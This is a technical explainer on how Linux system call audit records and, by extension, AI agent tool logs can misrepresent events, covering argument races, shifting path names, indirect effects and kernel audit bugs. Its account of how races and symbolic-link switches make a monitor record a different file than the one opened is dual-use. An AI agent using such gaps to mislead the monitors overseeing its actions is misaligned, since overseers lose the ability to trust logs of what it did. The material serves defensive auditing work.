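# Races and semantic gaps in system call audit records and AI agent tool logs

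## What an audit record contains and the three ways it can mislead

An audit trail is an operating system's log of what programs did: which program opened which file, under whose account, when, and with what result. Investigators use it after a break-in, and administrators use it to check who exercised a privilege. The US Defense Department's 1983 evaluation criteria required an audit trail in every system rated C2 or higher, on a scale from D up to A1. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* (1987) explained to manufacturers how to build one.

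An audit trail can be complete and well protected and still mislead its reader in three ways. An entry may contain a value that the kernel, the core of the operating system, did not use. An entry may describe a system call correctly but omit a change the program made in another way. Or every field may be correct, but the reader still cannot tell what the person was trying to do. Software that runs AI agents now keeps similar logs, with an entry for each action, and these can mislead in the same three ways.

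### What the entries refer to

The kernel is the only program with direct control of the processor, memory, disks and network devices. Every other program runs as a process with its own identity, permissions and memory, called user memory. The process can change its user memory at will, and the hardware keeps that memory separate from the kernel's. A process may contain several threads, which are lines of execution that run at the same time and share user memory, so one thread can overwrite what another has just written.

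A process cannot access the disk directly. To open a file or start another program, it makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. It puts the call's number and arguments in the processor's registers and transfers control to the kernel. Registers hold only numbers, so when an argument is text, such as a file name, the process passes the address in user memory where the text begins, and the kernel reads the text from there.

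Programs refer to files by path names, such as /home/ana/notes.txt. A relative path name, such as notes.txt, starts from the process's current working directory. The kernel resolves a path name one component at a time until it reaches an inode, the kernel's own object for the file. Each inode has a number that is unique within its file system. According to the Linux manual page *INODE(7)*, every file has an inode, which holds the file's metadata. A path name is a much weaker identifier than an inode number. Schaufler (2011), a kernel developer, explained on *linux-audit*, the mailing list for Linux's audit system, that the kernel has no internal concept of a path. A file can have many equally valid names, and only the inode number together with the file system could count as its real name.

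When a process opens a file, the system call returns a file descriptor, which the manual page *open(2)* defines as a small nonnegative integer that is an index into the process's table of open files. Later reads and writes identify the file by that integer instead of by name. The descriptor keeps referring to the same file even if someone removes the path name or points it at a different file.

### One file open, three records

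SUSE's *Understanding Linux audit* describes how a component of the Linux kernel intercepts system calls and collects information about them, and how a background program, auditd, writes the results to disk. The administrator loads rules that specify which events to keep. The National Computer Security Center had already noted that it is very hard to predict which events will matter later, and impossible to work out what is lost by leaving events out.

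Suppose Ana, whose user ID is 1000, types `cat notes.txt` in her home directory to print the file on the screen, and an audit rule covers that file. The log might then contain the following event, a constructed example that omits the group IDs and a few other fields.

```
type=SYSCALL msg=audit(1790000000.120:4101): arch=c000003e syscall=2
  success=yes exit=3 a0=7ffd5e0c1a42 a1=0 a2=0 a3=0 items=1
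  ppid=2200 pid=2314 auid=1000 uid=1000 comm="cat"
  exe="/usr/bin/cat" key="notes"
type=CWD msg=audit(1790000000.120:4101): cwd="/home/ana"
type=PATH msg=audit(1790000000.120:4101): item=0 name="notes.txt"
  inode=52177 dev=08:02 mode=0100644 ouid=1000 ogid=1000
```

All three records share the number after the colon, 4101, which identifies them as one event. The audit code in Faith's *auditsc.c*, a kernel source file, collects their fields at several points during the call.

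| Field | What it holds | Where the kernel gets it |
|---|---|---|
| msg | Time and event number | Kernel clock at the start of the call; a running counter |
| syscall, a0 to a3 | Which call (2 is open) and its first four arguments | Processor registers at the start of the call |
| success, exit | Whether the call worked, and the value it returned | The kernel's own result at the end of the call |
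| pid, ppid, uid | The process, its parent and its current user | The kernel's data about the process |
| auid | The user who originally logged in | Set at login; child processes inherit it |
| comm, exe | Short program name; path of the program file | The kernel's data about the process |
| key | A label for searching | The administrator's rule |
| cwd | Current working directory | The kernel's reference to that directory |
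| name | The path name in the request | The kernel's copy of the text in user memory |
| inode, dev, mode, ouid, ogid | The file's number, device, permissions and owners | The inode that the kernel reached |

The field a0 contains an address in Ana's process, which is useless after the process ends. The readable name is in the PATH record. For that record, the audit code keeps the copy of the name that the kernel made for its own use, rather than making a second one. A note at the top of *auditsc.c* credits the developer Stephen Tweedie with this idea.

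SUSE warns that the PATH record gives the path exactly as the program passed it. A reader has to join notes.txt to the directory in the CWD record to get /home/ana/notes.txt. The value 3 in the exit field is the new file descriptor. The meaning of the arguments depends on the call. For open, the second argument (a1) holds the flags, and 0 means read-only. Many programs now use a newer call, openat, which takes a directory as its first argument, so the flags move to a2. SUSE's commentary on its own sample event mistakenly explains a1 as 8000, a flag for large files, although the record has 0.

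A failed call leaves much the same records as a successful one. Red Hat's *Understanding Audit log files* describes an event in which an ordinary user tries to print the SSH server's configuration file, which only root may read. The SYSCALL record has success=no and exit=-13, the error code for "permission denied". The PATH record still contains the file's inode number, because the kernel found the file before refusing to open it. A PATH record on its own is therefore evidence that the kernel looked up a file, and the reader needs the SYSCALL record to learn whether the process got access.

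Red Hat's event also has a fourth record, PROCTITLE, which contains the command line. The kernel reads this from the process's own memory and keeps at most 128 bytes. The log stores it in hexadecimal so that a user cannot interfere with log parsing by putting odd characters in a command.

### Why audit belongs to the trusted part of the system

Someone who reads event 4101 a month later did not see Ana's process run, so they depend on whatever wrote the entry. If `cat` wrote its own entries, a faulty or malicious version could record anything, and the log would be only as reliable as the program under investigation. The kernel is better placed to write the entries because a process cannot open a file without it, so the kernel can record the same request it carries out.

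The National Computer Security Center turned this reasoning into a rule. It calls the trusted part the Trusted Computing Base, which comprises all the hardware, firmware and software protection mechanisms that together enforce a system's security policy. The mechanism that records events and the switch that turns auditing on and off must both belong to that base, and the system must protect them from modification and circumvention. At level C2, each entry must contain the time, the user's identity, the type of event, its success or failure and the name of the object. The Linux event above, four decades later, matches that list almost item by item.

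A "trusted" component here is one that everyone depends on, whether or not it works. SUSE points out that the audit framework only helps people trace malfunctions and exploits afterwards and does not protect against them.

Having the trusted kernel write the audit record doesn't guarantee that the record matches the event, because some of its contents come from the untrusted process. The kernel supplies the process number, inode and return value itself, but the program supplies the arguments and path name, and can also change its own comm label.

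### Three gaps between the record and the event

An audit record can be wrong whenever the recorder and the kernel take a value from different places or at different times. For example, a monitor that made its own copy of Ana's argument could record notes.txt while the kernel opened another file. One cause is an argument race, in which the text changes in user memory after the monitor reads it and before the kernel does. Another is that the same path name can lead to a different file from one moment to the next.

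Audit records can be accurate and still leave out part of what a process caused. Suppose Ana's process sends a message to a service that is already running, such as a database, and the service changes a file as a result. The kernel records the change, if a rule covers it, under the service's process rather than Ana's. A reader who collected only the entries for her process would miss it. Such a change is an indirect effect, and the gap here lies between the recorded call and the total effect.

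An audit record can mislead even when its values are right and nothing went unrecorded. Event 4101 would look the same whether Ana wanted to reread her notes, check that a damaged disk still worked, or copy the text for a competitor. This difference between what a record states and what its reader wants to know is called the semantic gap. Better kernel code cannot close it because the missing information was never in the kernel.

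Fixing one of these gaps does not fix the others. A kernel that records exactly the argument it used can still miss what a helper process did with the result. The order in which an investigator addresses the gaps also matters. It makes little sense to argue over why Ana opened a file before establishing that she opened that file, and an inference about her purpose can be wrong if half of what the program did took place in another process.

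### An untrue record and an altered one

A record with one of the three gaps is already misleading when auditd writes it to disk. This differs from tampering, the usual worry about logs, in which an intruder later deletes or edits the entries that reveal the intrusion.

A bug in Linux shows how an audit record can be faulty without any tampering. Moore (2014), in *[RFC PATCH] audit* described a fault that appeared when the kernel made several PATH records for one path. If the kernel found no existing entry that matched in both name and type, it created a new one and never filled in the name. To reproduce the fault, Moore set a rule on a directory and ran `touch`, a command that updates a file's time stamp, on a file inside it. Two of the three PATH records in the resulting event had the correct inode number, 393804, but had name=(null) where "test/567" should have been. The fix was a few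 lines of kernel code that assign the name to the new entry. An attentive reader would notice the missing name, but a wrong path name in the same field would look normal.

Protecting the finished log would not have helped. The National Computer Security Center's guide treats that protection as a separate requirement from the integrity of the recording mechanism. It also discusses write-once storage, on which an intruder would find it difficult to locate and change an old entry but could still add spurious entries or change audit data in memory before it reached the device. Modern techniques that seal a log with cryptographic signatures have the same limit. They can show that an entry has not changed since it was sealed, but an entry that already had name=(null) would be preserved with that value.

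Records can also be lost without tampering. When the queue of records waiting for auditd overflows, SUSE's system logs a warning and keeps running by default. An administrator who would rather stop the machine than lose records can set the kernel to halt immediately.

### Terms for AI agents

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works on a task by choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again. The model only produces text, so to act it outputs a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies the arguments, such as a file-reading tool and the path notes.txt. The harness is the software that runs the agent, passes messages between the model and the tools, and usually writes the log. Some installations also have a tool gateway, a component between the agent and its tools that forwards each tool call and can record it. If Ana asks an agent to summarise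 her notes, the tool that reads the file will normally make a system call like the one shown above, so a single action can leave one entry in the harness's log and another in the kernel's.

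## Argument races: when the auditor and the kernel read different values

The file name in event 4101 is reliable because the audit code kept the copy of the text that the kernel used to look up the file. Many other monitors sit between the program and the kernel, an arrangement called system call interposition, and inspect each call before the kernel carries it out. They read the text from the program's memory, and the kernel then reads it again. Their records can be wrong even when the monitor and the kernel both work correctly, because the memory can change between the two reads.

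### Two readings of one file name

Suppose Ana runs a program with two threads, A and B, under such a monitor.

| Step | What happens | Text in user memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thread A calls open and passes the address of a file name | notes.txt |
| 2 | The monitor copies the text at that address into its log | notes.txt |
| 3 | Thread B writes a different name at the same address | plans.txt |
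| 4 | The kernel copies the text and opens the file with that name | plans.txt |

The log now contains notes.txt, but the kernel opened plans.txt. This is an argument race, a kind of TOCTOU ("time of check to time of use") race in which something changes after one component examines it and before another uses it. Programmers call the two readings a double fetch. An ordinary bug in which thread B reuses memory too early would produce the same false entry as an attack.

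Reading the name at a different time does not remove the race. A monitor that reads it after the call may get a name that thread B wrote after the kernel opened the file. Comparing reads from before and after the call will catch some changes, but thread B could change the name and change it back between them, so two matching reads do not prove that the kernel used the same name.

To guarantee a faithful record, the monitor and the kernel must use the same copy of the argument, and no program must be able to change that copy until the kernel has finished with it. A monitor that protects its own copy still fails to meet these conditions if the kernel then copies the argument from the program's memory again.

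### Which arguments can change

*Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes these races, drawing on several years of work on Janus, a sandbox that restricts what an untrusted program can do. Janus had two parts. A kernel module, mod_janus, intercepted each sensitive system call and put the calling process to sleep. An ordinary process, janus, then fetched the details of the call from the module, compared them with a policy file and returned "allow" or "deny". If it returned "allow", the kernel resumed the call as normal.

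Janus was built to refuse system calls, not record them, but Garfinkel pointed out that the faults that let a program escape a sandbox also let it mislead a tool that only watches calls. An audit system is such a tool. Its job is harder in some ways, because a sandbox can refuse a call that would make later ones difficult to interpret, while an audit system has to interpret whatever the program does.

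Arguments that are plain numbers are safe from argument races. They travel in the processor's registers, which the kernel copies into its own memory at the start of a system call. After that, other processes can change the arguments only through a tracing interface such as ptrace, which debuggers use. In event 4101, this protects a0 to a3, including the flags that made the request read-only. However, a0 holds an address, and the text stored at that address is not protected.

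Path names, socket addresses (the network address and port that a program wants to use) and the list of arguments for a new program stay in user memory when a system call starts. The kernel receives only a pointer, the address where the data begins. The code for each call copies the data just before it needs it, and an interposed monitor reads the data after the call starts but before this copy is made.

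Other threads can't change a number passed in a register, but they can change what it refers to. In one of Garfinkel's examples, Janus checks that file descriptor 7 is a TCP socket, and another thread makes 7 refer to a different type of socket before the kernel acts. A log entry that listed descriptor 7 as a TCP socket would have the right number but the wrong socket type.

The calling thread is asleep while the monitor works, so it can't rewrite its own arguments. Only another thread of the same process, a process that shares memory with it, or a process with debugging access can change the text itself. If none of these exists, the monitor and the kernel will read the same text, even though they make separate copies.

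### Garfinkel's repairs and their costs

Janus eventually copied the arguments into the kernel. When mod_janus intercepted a call, it checked a table to see whether the call had arguments in user memory. If so, it copied them into a kernel buffer reserved for the calling thread and changed the pointers in the thread's registers to point to that buffer. It also set a flag that let this one call take its arguments from kernel memory. The janus process read the same buffer, so the policy check and the system call used a single copy that untrusted programs could not access. Garfinkel liked this fix mainly because it was easy to verify as correct, even for multithreaded programs.

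The copying code made up about 25% of mod_janus, or fewer than 500 lines of C, which Garfinkel did not consider a major penalty. He was more worried about the risk of a new kind of error. System calls normally cannot take their arguments from kernel memory, and Janus had to lift that restriction. If the module ever failed to redirect a pointer, even one nested inside another argument, the untrusted program might gain access to the kernel's own data. The table reduced this risk by keeping the special treatment of each call in one place, where a reviewer could check it.

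Earlier versions of Janus kept the copied arguments in the untrusted program's address space, in a region the program could read but not write. This needs much less kernel code, but a process can normally change the protection of its own memory or map something else in its place, so Janus had to police every system call that could do so (mprotect, mmap and mremap). Another tool, Subterfugue, did the same using only ptrace, with no kernel changes, but copying arguments that way was prohibitively slow. Garfinkel abandoned the protected region because of doubts about its security and speed.

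The monitor can also leave the arguments where they are and make sure that nothing else can write to them. It can refuse the calls that create threads and shared memory, or it can check that the memory holding an argument is private. This check is not enough when a process maps a file as "private", because the kernel may not make a separate copy until the process first writes to that memory, and until then changes to the file can show through. The monitor therefore has to read the argument and write the same bytes back, which forces the kernel to make the copy.

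Refusing shared memory requires no kernel changes and little work, but it rules out whole classes of program. Garfinkel thought this acceptable for many uses because relatively few Linux applications had more than one thread in 2003. It would exclude too much now that browsers, databases and most language runtimes depend on threads. The approach suits an audit system even less, because a recorder that only observes cannot refuse anything. At most, it could mark an entry as unreliable when the argument was in shared memory.

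Watson (2012), in *New approaches to operating system security extensibility*, found fundamental and easily exploited concurrency flaws in system call interposition, which was by then popular in research and commercial products. To address them, Watson moved the checks into the kernel, where they could work with the kernel's own locking.

### How Linux copies names and addresses

Linux's audit system runs inside the kernel and meets the single-copy condition for path names. The kernel function getname() copies the path name from user memory into a kernel buffer. According to a commit message for the kernel's *vfs* code, the layer that handles files, getname() returns a structure instead of bare text so that audit information can be passed along with the name.

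The kernel handles socket addresses similarly. According to a comment in the Linux kernel source, move_addr_to_kernel copies a socket address into kernel space. The Kernel Hackers Manual's *__audit_sockaddr* (2014) describes the function that records addresses for bind, connect and sendto. That function takes an address in kernel space, not a pointer into the program's memory.

Some system calls look up a path name again if the first attempt fails in certain ways. Until 2026, nine kernel functions copied the name from user memory again for each attempt. *get rid of audit_reusename()* (Viro, 2026) explains that the audit code worked around this by remembering the address each name came from and returning the earlier copy if the kernel requested a name from the same address again.

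As a result, auditing slightly changed the kernel's behavior. A second attempt used the first copy when auditing was on and a new one when it was off. The audit code also merged two path names into one entry if a call passed them at the same address, but recorded two entries for identical names at different addresses. Because a compiler can store identical strings only once, the same source code could produce one entry or two depending on how it was compiled.

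The patches in Viro's *struct filename series* (2026) change calls such as chdir and chroot to copy the path name only once, before any retry begins. This made the workaround unnecessary, so Viro removed it. Torvalds accepted the patches into the main kernel on 10 February 2026 (*Merge tag 'pull-filename'*, 2026). They are therefore part of Linux 7.0, which came out on 12 April, according to Corbet's *The first half of the 7.1 merge window* (2026).

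### A double read in Linux's own audit code

The audit code treated the argument list of a new program differently, and there it did have a double read. When Ana types `cat notes.txt`, her shell starts `cat` through the system call execve and passes it the words "cat" and "notes.txt". The kernel copies these words into the new program's memory. If a rule covers the call, the audit code writes an EXECVE record with the number of arguments and the text of each one, labelled a0, a1 and so on. (In a SYSCALL record the same labels hold register values.)

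To write this record, the audit code read the words back from the new program's memory. According to comments in the old code, its programmers thought this was safe because the kernel had only just put the text there and user programs had not yet had access to that memory. The second assumption was wrong. Pengfei Wang reported the problem in 2016, and it is listed as CVE-2016-6136 in the public catalogue of security flaws.

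Red Hat's bug report, *CVE-2016-6136 kernel* (Nemec, 2016), identifies the two reads. The audit code scanned the argument for non-ASCII characters, then fetched the whole argument again and wrote it to the log. If the first read found no such characters, the code logged the argument as plain text. Otherwise it used hexadecimal, which the PROCTITLE record also uses to protect against odd characters in a command.

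If the text changed between the two reads, the audit code applied a decision about the first version to the second. Characters that it should have encoded could then enter the log raw and cause parsers to misread it. The record could also show different arguments from those the program started with. The official description in OSV's *CVE-2016-6136* (2016) covers both problems, stating that a local user could bypass the character restrictions or disrupt system call auditing.

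The old code fetched the text a second time only if the argument was at least 7,500 bytes long, or 3,750 bytes if it needed hexadecimal. For anything shorter, it logged the copy it had just checked, so an investigator reading logs from that period doesn't need to worry that the second fetch altered a command such as `cat notes.txt`.

OSV lists the flaw as affecting Linux up to version 4.7 and gives it a severity of 4.7 out of 10. An attacker needed an account on the machine, and the attack was hard to carry out. OSV rates the possible damage to integrity as "high" and to confidentiality and availability as "none". A medium score seems fair for the machine as a whole, but an audit log has little value without integrity. Red Hat rated the flaw "moderate" and released the fix for version 7 of its enterprise system on 3 November 2016. It released the fix for version 6 on 23 February 2017, more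 than seven months after Nemec opened the bug report.

Paul Moore wrote the fix as commit 43761473c254, and Kroah-Hartman (2016) circulated it for the stable version of the kernel. The new code copies the argument's text into a kernel buffer once, then checks and logs that copy. An argument too long for the buffer arrives in several pieces, and checking the first piece does not show which format the rest needs, so the code always logs such arguments in hexadecimal.

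Moore noted that the original code had actually read the argument three times, because it measured the length first. The new code still takes this extra measurement from the program's memory, because the record format requires the total length of a very long argument to come before its text. Moore considered copying the whole argument at once too wasteful of memory. Nothing else in the new code depends on the measurement, and the code replaces it with a trustworthy value when it can. A comment warns programmers never to rely on it for anything serious, and investigators should treat the length field of a very long argument with the same caution.

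The fix made the check and the log entry agree, but it did not meet the single-copy condition. Moore's version, like the old code, reads the arguments from the new program's memory. If something altered them after the kernel put them there and before the audit code read them, the record would contain the altered arguments in a valid format. The same audit system therefore gives a weaker guarantee for EXECVE records from this code than for the name field of a PATH record.

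### Deciding from another process's memory

Programmers can still build an interposed monitor on Linux without writing a kernel module. The kernel's seccomp facility lets a process install a filter, a small program that runs inside the kernel at the start of each system call and decides how to handle it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that such filters cannot suffer from TOCTOU races, because they cannot follow pointers. They can read only the call number and register values. A filter could stop Ana's program from opening any file for writing, since that depends on a flag in a register, but it could not single out notes.txt.

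Since version 5.0, Linux has offered a way around this limit. The filter can suspend a call and notify another process, the supervisor. The supervisor can read the path name from a special file that represents the suspended program's memory. It can then supply its own result, in which case the kernel never executes the original call, or (since version 5.5) tell the kernel to continue.

The Linux manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)* warns against using this mechanism to make security decisions about a call. If the supervisor replies "continue", the kernel reads the arguments from the program's memory, and they may have changed while the supervisor was deciding. A supervisor should therefore let a call continue only if the kernel or another security mechanism is certain to block a harmful version of it. The warning is about permission, but it applies equally to records. A supervisor that logs the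 path name and then replies "continue" repeats the four steps in the table above.

The kernel documentation sounds more permissive than the manual page. It recommends that a supervisor copy all the arguments into its own memory before making any policy decision, so that the decision is "atomic". This prevents the supervisor from checking one version of the text and acting on another, as Linux's audit code did before 2016. But it does not affect what the kernel reads afterwards, so the manual page is the safer guide for a call that continues.

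Even when no attacker is involved, the supervisor can also read text that was never an argument. A signal from the kernel can interrupt the suspended program, which may then abandon its call and reuse the memory for something else. Or the program can end, and the kernel can give its process ID to an unrelated process, whose memory the supervisor then opens by mistake. The manual page's remedy is to check with the kernel, after each read and before using the result, that the original call is still waiting. An interrupted call may also restart and produce a new notification, so a log with one line per notification could list a single request several times.

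A supervisor can meet the single-copy condition by carrying out the request itself. The manual page has a sample program that supervises directory creation. If the requested name begins with /tmp/, the supervisor creates the directory from its own copy of the name and returns a result. The name it prints is then the name it used, even if the original text has changed. If the name begins with "./", the supervisor tells the kernel to continue, so the name it prints may differ from the one the kernel uses.

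When the supervisor carries out the request, the new directory becomes an indirect effect of the program that asked for it. This makes the kernel's audit trail harder to interpret, because the record has the right name but belongs to the supervisor's process, not to that program.

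## Path names: when the recorded name does not identify the file

Even when a monitor and the kernel use the same copy of a path name, they can resolve it to different files, because other processes can change the directories and links between the two lookups. An audit record can therefore contain the exact name the program passed without identifying the file it opened.

According to the Linux man page *path_resolution(7)*, the kernel resolves a name that begins with a slash from the process's root directory instead of its working directory. If a component is a symbolic link, a small file that contains another path name, the kernel resolves that name and continues from there. After 40 links in one lookup, it returns an error. The kernel doesn't lock the whole path during the lookup, so each step depends on what the directory contains at that moment.

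### A deployment that moves a link

Suppose a web service keeps each release in its own directory, such as /srv/app/releases/41, and a symbolic link called /srv/app/current points to the release in use. Programs open /srv/app/current/settings.conf, so they don't need the release number. To deploy release 42, a deployment tool creates a new link to releases/42 and renames it over the old one. This is an ordinary way to deploy software and involves no attack.

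A worker process happens to open its settings during the switch, while a monitor outside the kernel logs its calls.

| Step | What happens | Where "current" leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The worker calls open with /srv/app/current/settings.conf | Release 41 |
| 2 | The monitor logs that name | Release 41 |
| 3 | The deployment tool renames the new link over the old one | Release 42 |
| 4 | The kernel looks up "current" and opens the file | Release 42 |

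If steps 3 and 4 had happened in the opposite order, the worker would have read release 41's settings, and the monitor's entry would have been the same. Linux's own audit records would differ in one field. These two are constructed and shortened:

```
name="/srv/app/current/settings.conf" inode=61041 dev=08:02
name="/srv/app/current/settings.conf" inode=70912 dev=08:02
```

The first number belongs to the file in release 41 and the second to the file in release 42. The time stamps can't replace this field, because the audit code records the time at the start of the call, before the lookup. An open stamped a millisecond before the deployment tool's rename may still have gone through the new link. Garfinkel noted that the order in which processes make calls does not strictly determine the order in which the calls finish.

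### Three identifiers and how they age

In September 2011 John Feuerstein asked the *linux-audit* list how to log every change to a directory tree. Schaufler replied on 3 October that the kernel has no concept of a path, and that the best an audit system can do is record the path name requested, the path name resolved and the inode number.

The requested name shows that the worker asked for whatever release was current, which matters if an investigator suspects that someone had set the worker to use an old one. The resolved name, /srv/app/releases/42/settings.conf, lets a reader see which release that was. The inode number and device together identify the file itself. A Linux PATH record holds the requested name and the inode but not the resolved name, so the reader has to work out from other evidence that inode 70912 was the file in release 42.

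The three also stop being useful at different times. Suppose the worker opened release 42's file, and an auditor uses the record months later, after the changes listed in the left-hand column.

| Later change | Requested name leads to | Resolved name leads to | Inode number belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The link moves on to release 43 | Release 43's file | The original file | The original file |
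| An administrator then moves release 42 to /srv/app/old/42 | Release 43's file | Nothing | The original file |
| Or someone rebuilds release 42 under its old name and keeps the original elsewhere | Release 43's file | A different file | The original file |
| Or a cleanup job deletes release 42 | Release 43's file | Nothing | Nothing, or an unrelated newer file |

The inode number lasts longest, but only within one file system. Moving a file to another disk copies it and deletes the original, and the copy gets a new number. Deletion is a bigger problem for the auditor. Schaufler explained that the kernel keeps an inode as long as it has a name of some kind, either a directory entry or an open file descriptor, and then discards it. The file system can give the same number to the next file created. An old record would then seem to refer to the new file, which did not exist when the record was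 made.

An auditor can guard against this by also logging renames, new links and deletions under /srv/app. The log then shows when 70912 stopped being the settings file. However, the three identifiers don't cover the file's contents, so all three stay the same if someone edits settings.conf in place. Only a copy or a cryptographic hash of the file would show what the worker read.

### Names relative to a directory

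Feuerstein's question came from a test with the file /tmp/dir/file. The test program opened the directory /tmp/dir, received file descriptor 3, and used the unlinkat system call to delete "file" relative to that descriptor. The event had a working directory of /tmp and two PATH records, one for the parent directory and one with the name "file". A reader who joins the name to the working directory, as one must for Ana's notes.txt, gets /tmp/file, which the program never touched.

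The record for the parent directory was also inconsistent. It gave the name as /tmp but had inode number 58781, which belonged to /tmp/dir. Feuerstein suspected a bug. He added that the names would have been the same if the program had deleted a file several directories further down.

The preceding event in the log contained the missing information. It showed the same process opening "dir", with inode 58781. Feuerstein rightly thought an investigator could not count on finding such an event. The usual rules log only writes and attribute changes, and this open was read-only. The program might also have opened the directory weeks earlier, or another process might have opened it and passed the descriptor over a Unix domain socket, a channel between processes on one machine.

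Steve Grubb, who had raised the same problem about five years earlier, replied that the people working on audit at the time had suggested logging every open and reconstructing the path afterwards. Grubb thought this dodged the problem, because there are too many opens to log them all in case one is needed. Schaufler expected no solution soon and added that UNIX audit systems had always had this problem.

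Using unlinkat is good practice, though it can make the log less readable. The standard `rm -r` command uses it to prevent races, because a descriptor keeps referring to the same directory even if that directory is renamed or replaced. The worker in the deployment example could protect itself in the same way by opening the release directory once and reading every file relative to it. All its settings would then come from a single release, but the log would contain only "settings.conf".

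A relative name without a descriptor depends on the working directory, which threads can also share. Garfinkel describes one thread opening a file by a relative name while another changes the working directory for both. The name then refers to a different location, although neither thread has changed its text or the file system.

Linux's CWD record doesn't always show the directory the kernel used to look up a relative path. In the code from *Overhaul the audit filename handling* (Moore, 2015), the audit system saves the working directory when it stores the call's first path name. If another thread changes the directory after that but before the lookup, the CWD record will contain the old directory. The inode number in the PATH record will still be right, because it comes from the lookup.

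Renaming a directory can similarly change which file a name containing ".." (the parent directory) identifies. If someone moves a process's working directory to another part of the directory tree, ".." leads to the new parent, although the process has done nothing. Garfinkel observed that programmers knew symbolic link races well but had hardly studied this kind, though it did not seem limited to tools like Janus.

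### Hard links, roots and mounts

A directory entry joins one name to one inode, and several entries, called hard links, may refer to the same inode. Unlike a symbolic link, a hard link contains no path name. If Ana's notes.txt is also available as /srv/share/plan.txt, a search of the log for "notes.txt" will miss every access through the second name. A search for the file's inode, 52177 on device 08:02, will find accesses through both names.

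Linux also decides whether a rule on a single file applies by comparing the inode number and device stored with the rule to those of the file, as the code in *widen ino fields to u64* shows (Layton, 2026). A rule on notes.txt therefore catches access through plan.txt, another name for the same file.

Symbolic links make audit rules that name a path less predictable, because the kernel resolves the directory part of the path when the administrator loads the rule. If /srv/app/current points to release 41 at that time, a rule on /srv/app/current/settings.conf still applies to release 41's file after the link switches to a new release. The kernel doesn't record access to the new release's file until the administrator reloads the rule. A rule on the whole releases directory would avoid this.

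Even a name that starts with a slash can refer to different files in different processes. According to the Linux man-pages, a process inherits its root directory from its parent and can change it with the chroot system call. If a process's root is /srv/jail, its /etc/hosts is the file that a process with the usual root would open as /srv/jail/etc/hosts.

Mounting a file system also changes what path names refer to. It attaches the file system to a directory, and that directory's path name then leads to the new file system instead of what was there before. A process can also have its own mount namespace, a private set of mounted file systems. Containers use this to give each application what looks like its own machine. Two containers can open /etc/hosts at the same time and read unrelated files, but their PATH records will contain the same name.

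An inode number is therefore of little use without the device number, since both files might have the number 2057 on different file systems. The device number in Feuerstein's records was 00:0e. Linux uses 00 as the first half for file systems that have no disk device of their own, such as those held in memory. The kernel chooses the second half when it mounts them, so the same device number may refer to a different file system after a restart.

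Schaufler considered recording the route the kernel took to each inode, and concluded that hard links, symbolic links, mount points and namespaces together make it impossible to identify a file from its route alone. The resolved name helps explain the record to the reader, but it can't replace the inode number.

### Why looking the name up first does not help

A monitor could follow the links itself and log the result. In the deployment example, it would find that "current" pointed to release 41 and log /srv/app/releases/41/settings.conf. The kernel would do its own lookup after the switch and open the file in release 42. The logged path would look more precise than the requested name, which was only ambiguous, but it would identify the wrong file.

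Some of the tools Garfinkel described went further and replaced the program's argument with the resolved name. This would handle the deployment case, because the kernel would no longer look up "current". But the resolved name is still a path name, and another process can rename one of its directories or replace any component with a link before the kernel reaches it. Replacing the argument also changes which file the worker reads, and an audit system is not supposed to affect that.

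A monitor can also resolve a path to the wrong file without any race, because its root directory may differ from the monitored program's. Similarly, /proc/self/cwd leads to the working directory of whichever process looks it up, so a monitor that resolves it finds its own directory. Janus first resolved names in its ordinary process and made such mistakes. Garfinkel then had the kernel module call the kernel's own name resolution function on behalf of the monitored program, which also made the policy engine several hundred lines shorter. The result was now correct at the time of the module's lookup, but the kernel still looked up the name again later, when the result could be different.

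Garfinkel also tried to forbid the operations that cause the trouble, and described three attempts that failed:

- Janus could stop a program from creating links to protected files, but it would overlook links that already existed or that other processes made.
- It could forbid creating or renaming any link, but a program could still rename a directory that contained one.
- It could have the kernel refuse a link in the last component of a name, but that left every earlier component unprotected.

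Linux has since added openat2, a system call that lets programs close the last of these holes. Its RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS flag makes the lookup fail at any symbolic link, and its RESOLVE_NO_XDEV flag makes it fail at a mount point. The worker could not use the first flag with "current", because that arrangement depends on a symbolic link.

Garfinkel's solution was to make the program go through the path one directory at a time, reading each link before following it. As long as no other thread shares the program's working directory, nothing can change between the monitor's check of a step and the step itself. Janus could enforce this by making the program issue the right calls, by replacing its library functions, or by sending all file access through a proxy process. This approach seems burdensome for an audit system, because it turns a single open into a long series of entries that someone has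 to reassemble.

A much simpler method is for the kernel to record the inode at the end of the lookup it has to do anyway.

### How Linux joins a name to an inode

When the kernel copies a path name from the program's memory, the audit code adds an entry for it to a list for the current call. When the lookup succeeds, the function audit_inode fills in the entry's inode number, device, permissions and owner. At the end of the call, the audit code turns each entry into a PATH record. In the deployment example, the record therefore has the right inode number whichever release the worker reaches.

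audit_inode has to find the list entry that belongs to a name. It originally received only the name's text and searched the list for it. Layton's patch *make audit_inode take struct filename* passes it the kernel's name object instead. That object holds the text and a pointer to its list entry, so the function can usually follow the pointer instead of searching.

Calls that create or delete a file are harder to record because they involve a directory as well as the file. The audit code gives each entry a type, such as PARENT for the directory and NORMAL for an ordinary lookup. Layton described a fault in this handling. If a call failed after the kernel had found the directory but before the audit code processed the file, the record paired the file's full path with the directory's inode number. A reader who relied on the number would have confused the directory with the file. The fix indicates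 to audit_inode from the start that the lookup is for a parent directory, so the function can shorten the name to the directory's path.

### The repairs of 2014 and 2015

The name=(null) entries that Moore repaired in 2014 came from the same matching code. In Moore's `touch` test, the existing entry for the path had type PARENT, but the code needed one with type NORMAL. An investigator who searched the log for the file's name could have missed the event, although a search by inode number would have found it.

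Moore's final commit is dated 22 December 2014. A bug report on Launchpad, Ubuntu's bug tracker, lists the kernels that failed a test for this fault, which range from version 3.13 to a build of 3.18.9 from March 2015, more than two months after the commit. Versions 3.2 and 3.19 passed. Linux audit logs from that period may be missing names.

The repair soon caused a worse problem. It put a pointer to the existing text into the new entry, on the assumption that the kernel would keep the text until the end of the call. Moore found that the kernel sometimes freed the text earlier, and the audit code then used the freed memory. The kernel can reuse that memory for anything, including another path name, so a record might have contained text unrelated to the call, whereas name=(null) at least shows that something is missing.

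Moore's first fix, a stopgap, gave the audit system its own copy of the name, which it freed when it had finished. The copy could fail if memory was short, and the name would again be missing. The change also made the code compare names by their text instead of by their addresses. Text does not reliably tell entries apart, because one call can use the same relative name twice, as when it moves notes.txt from one directory to another.

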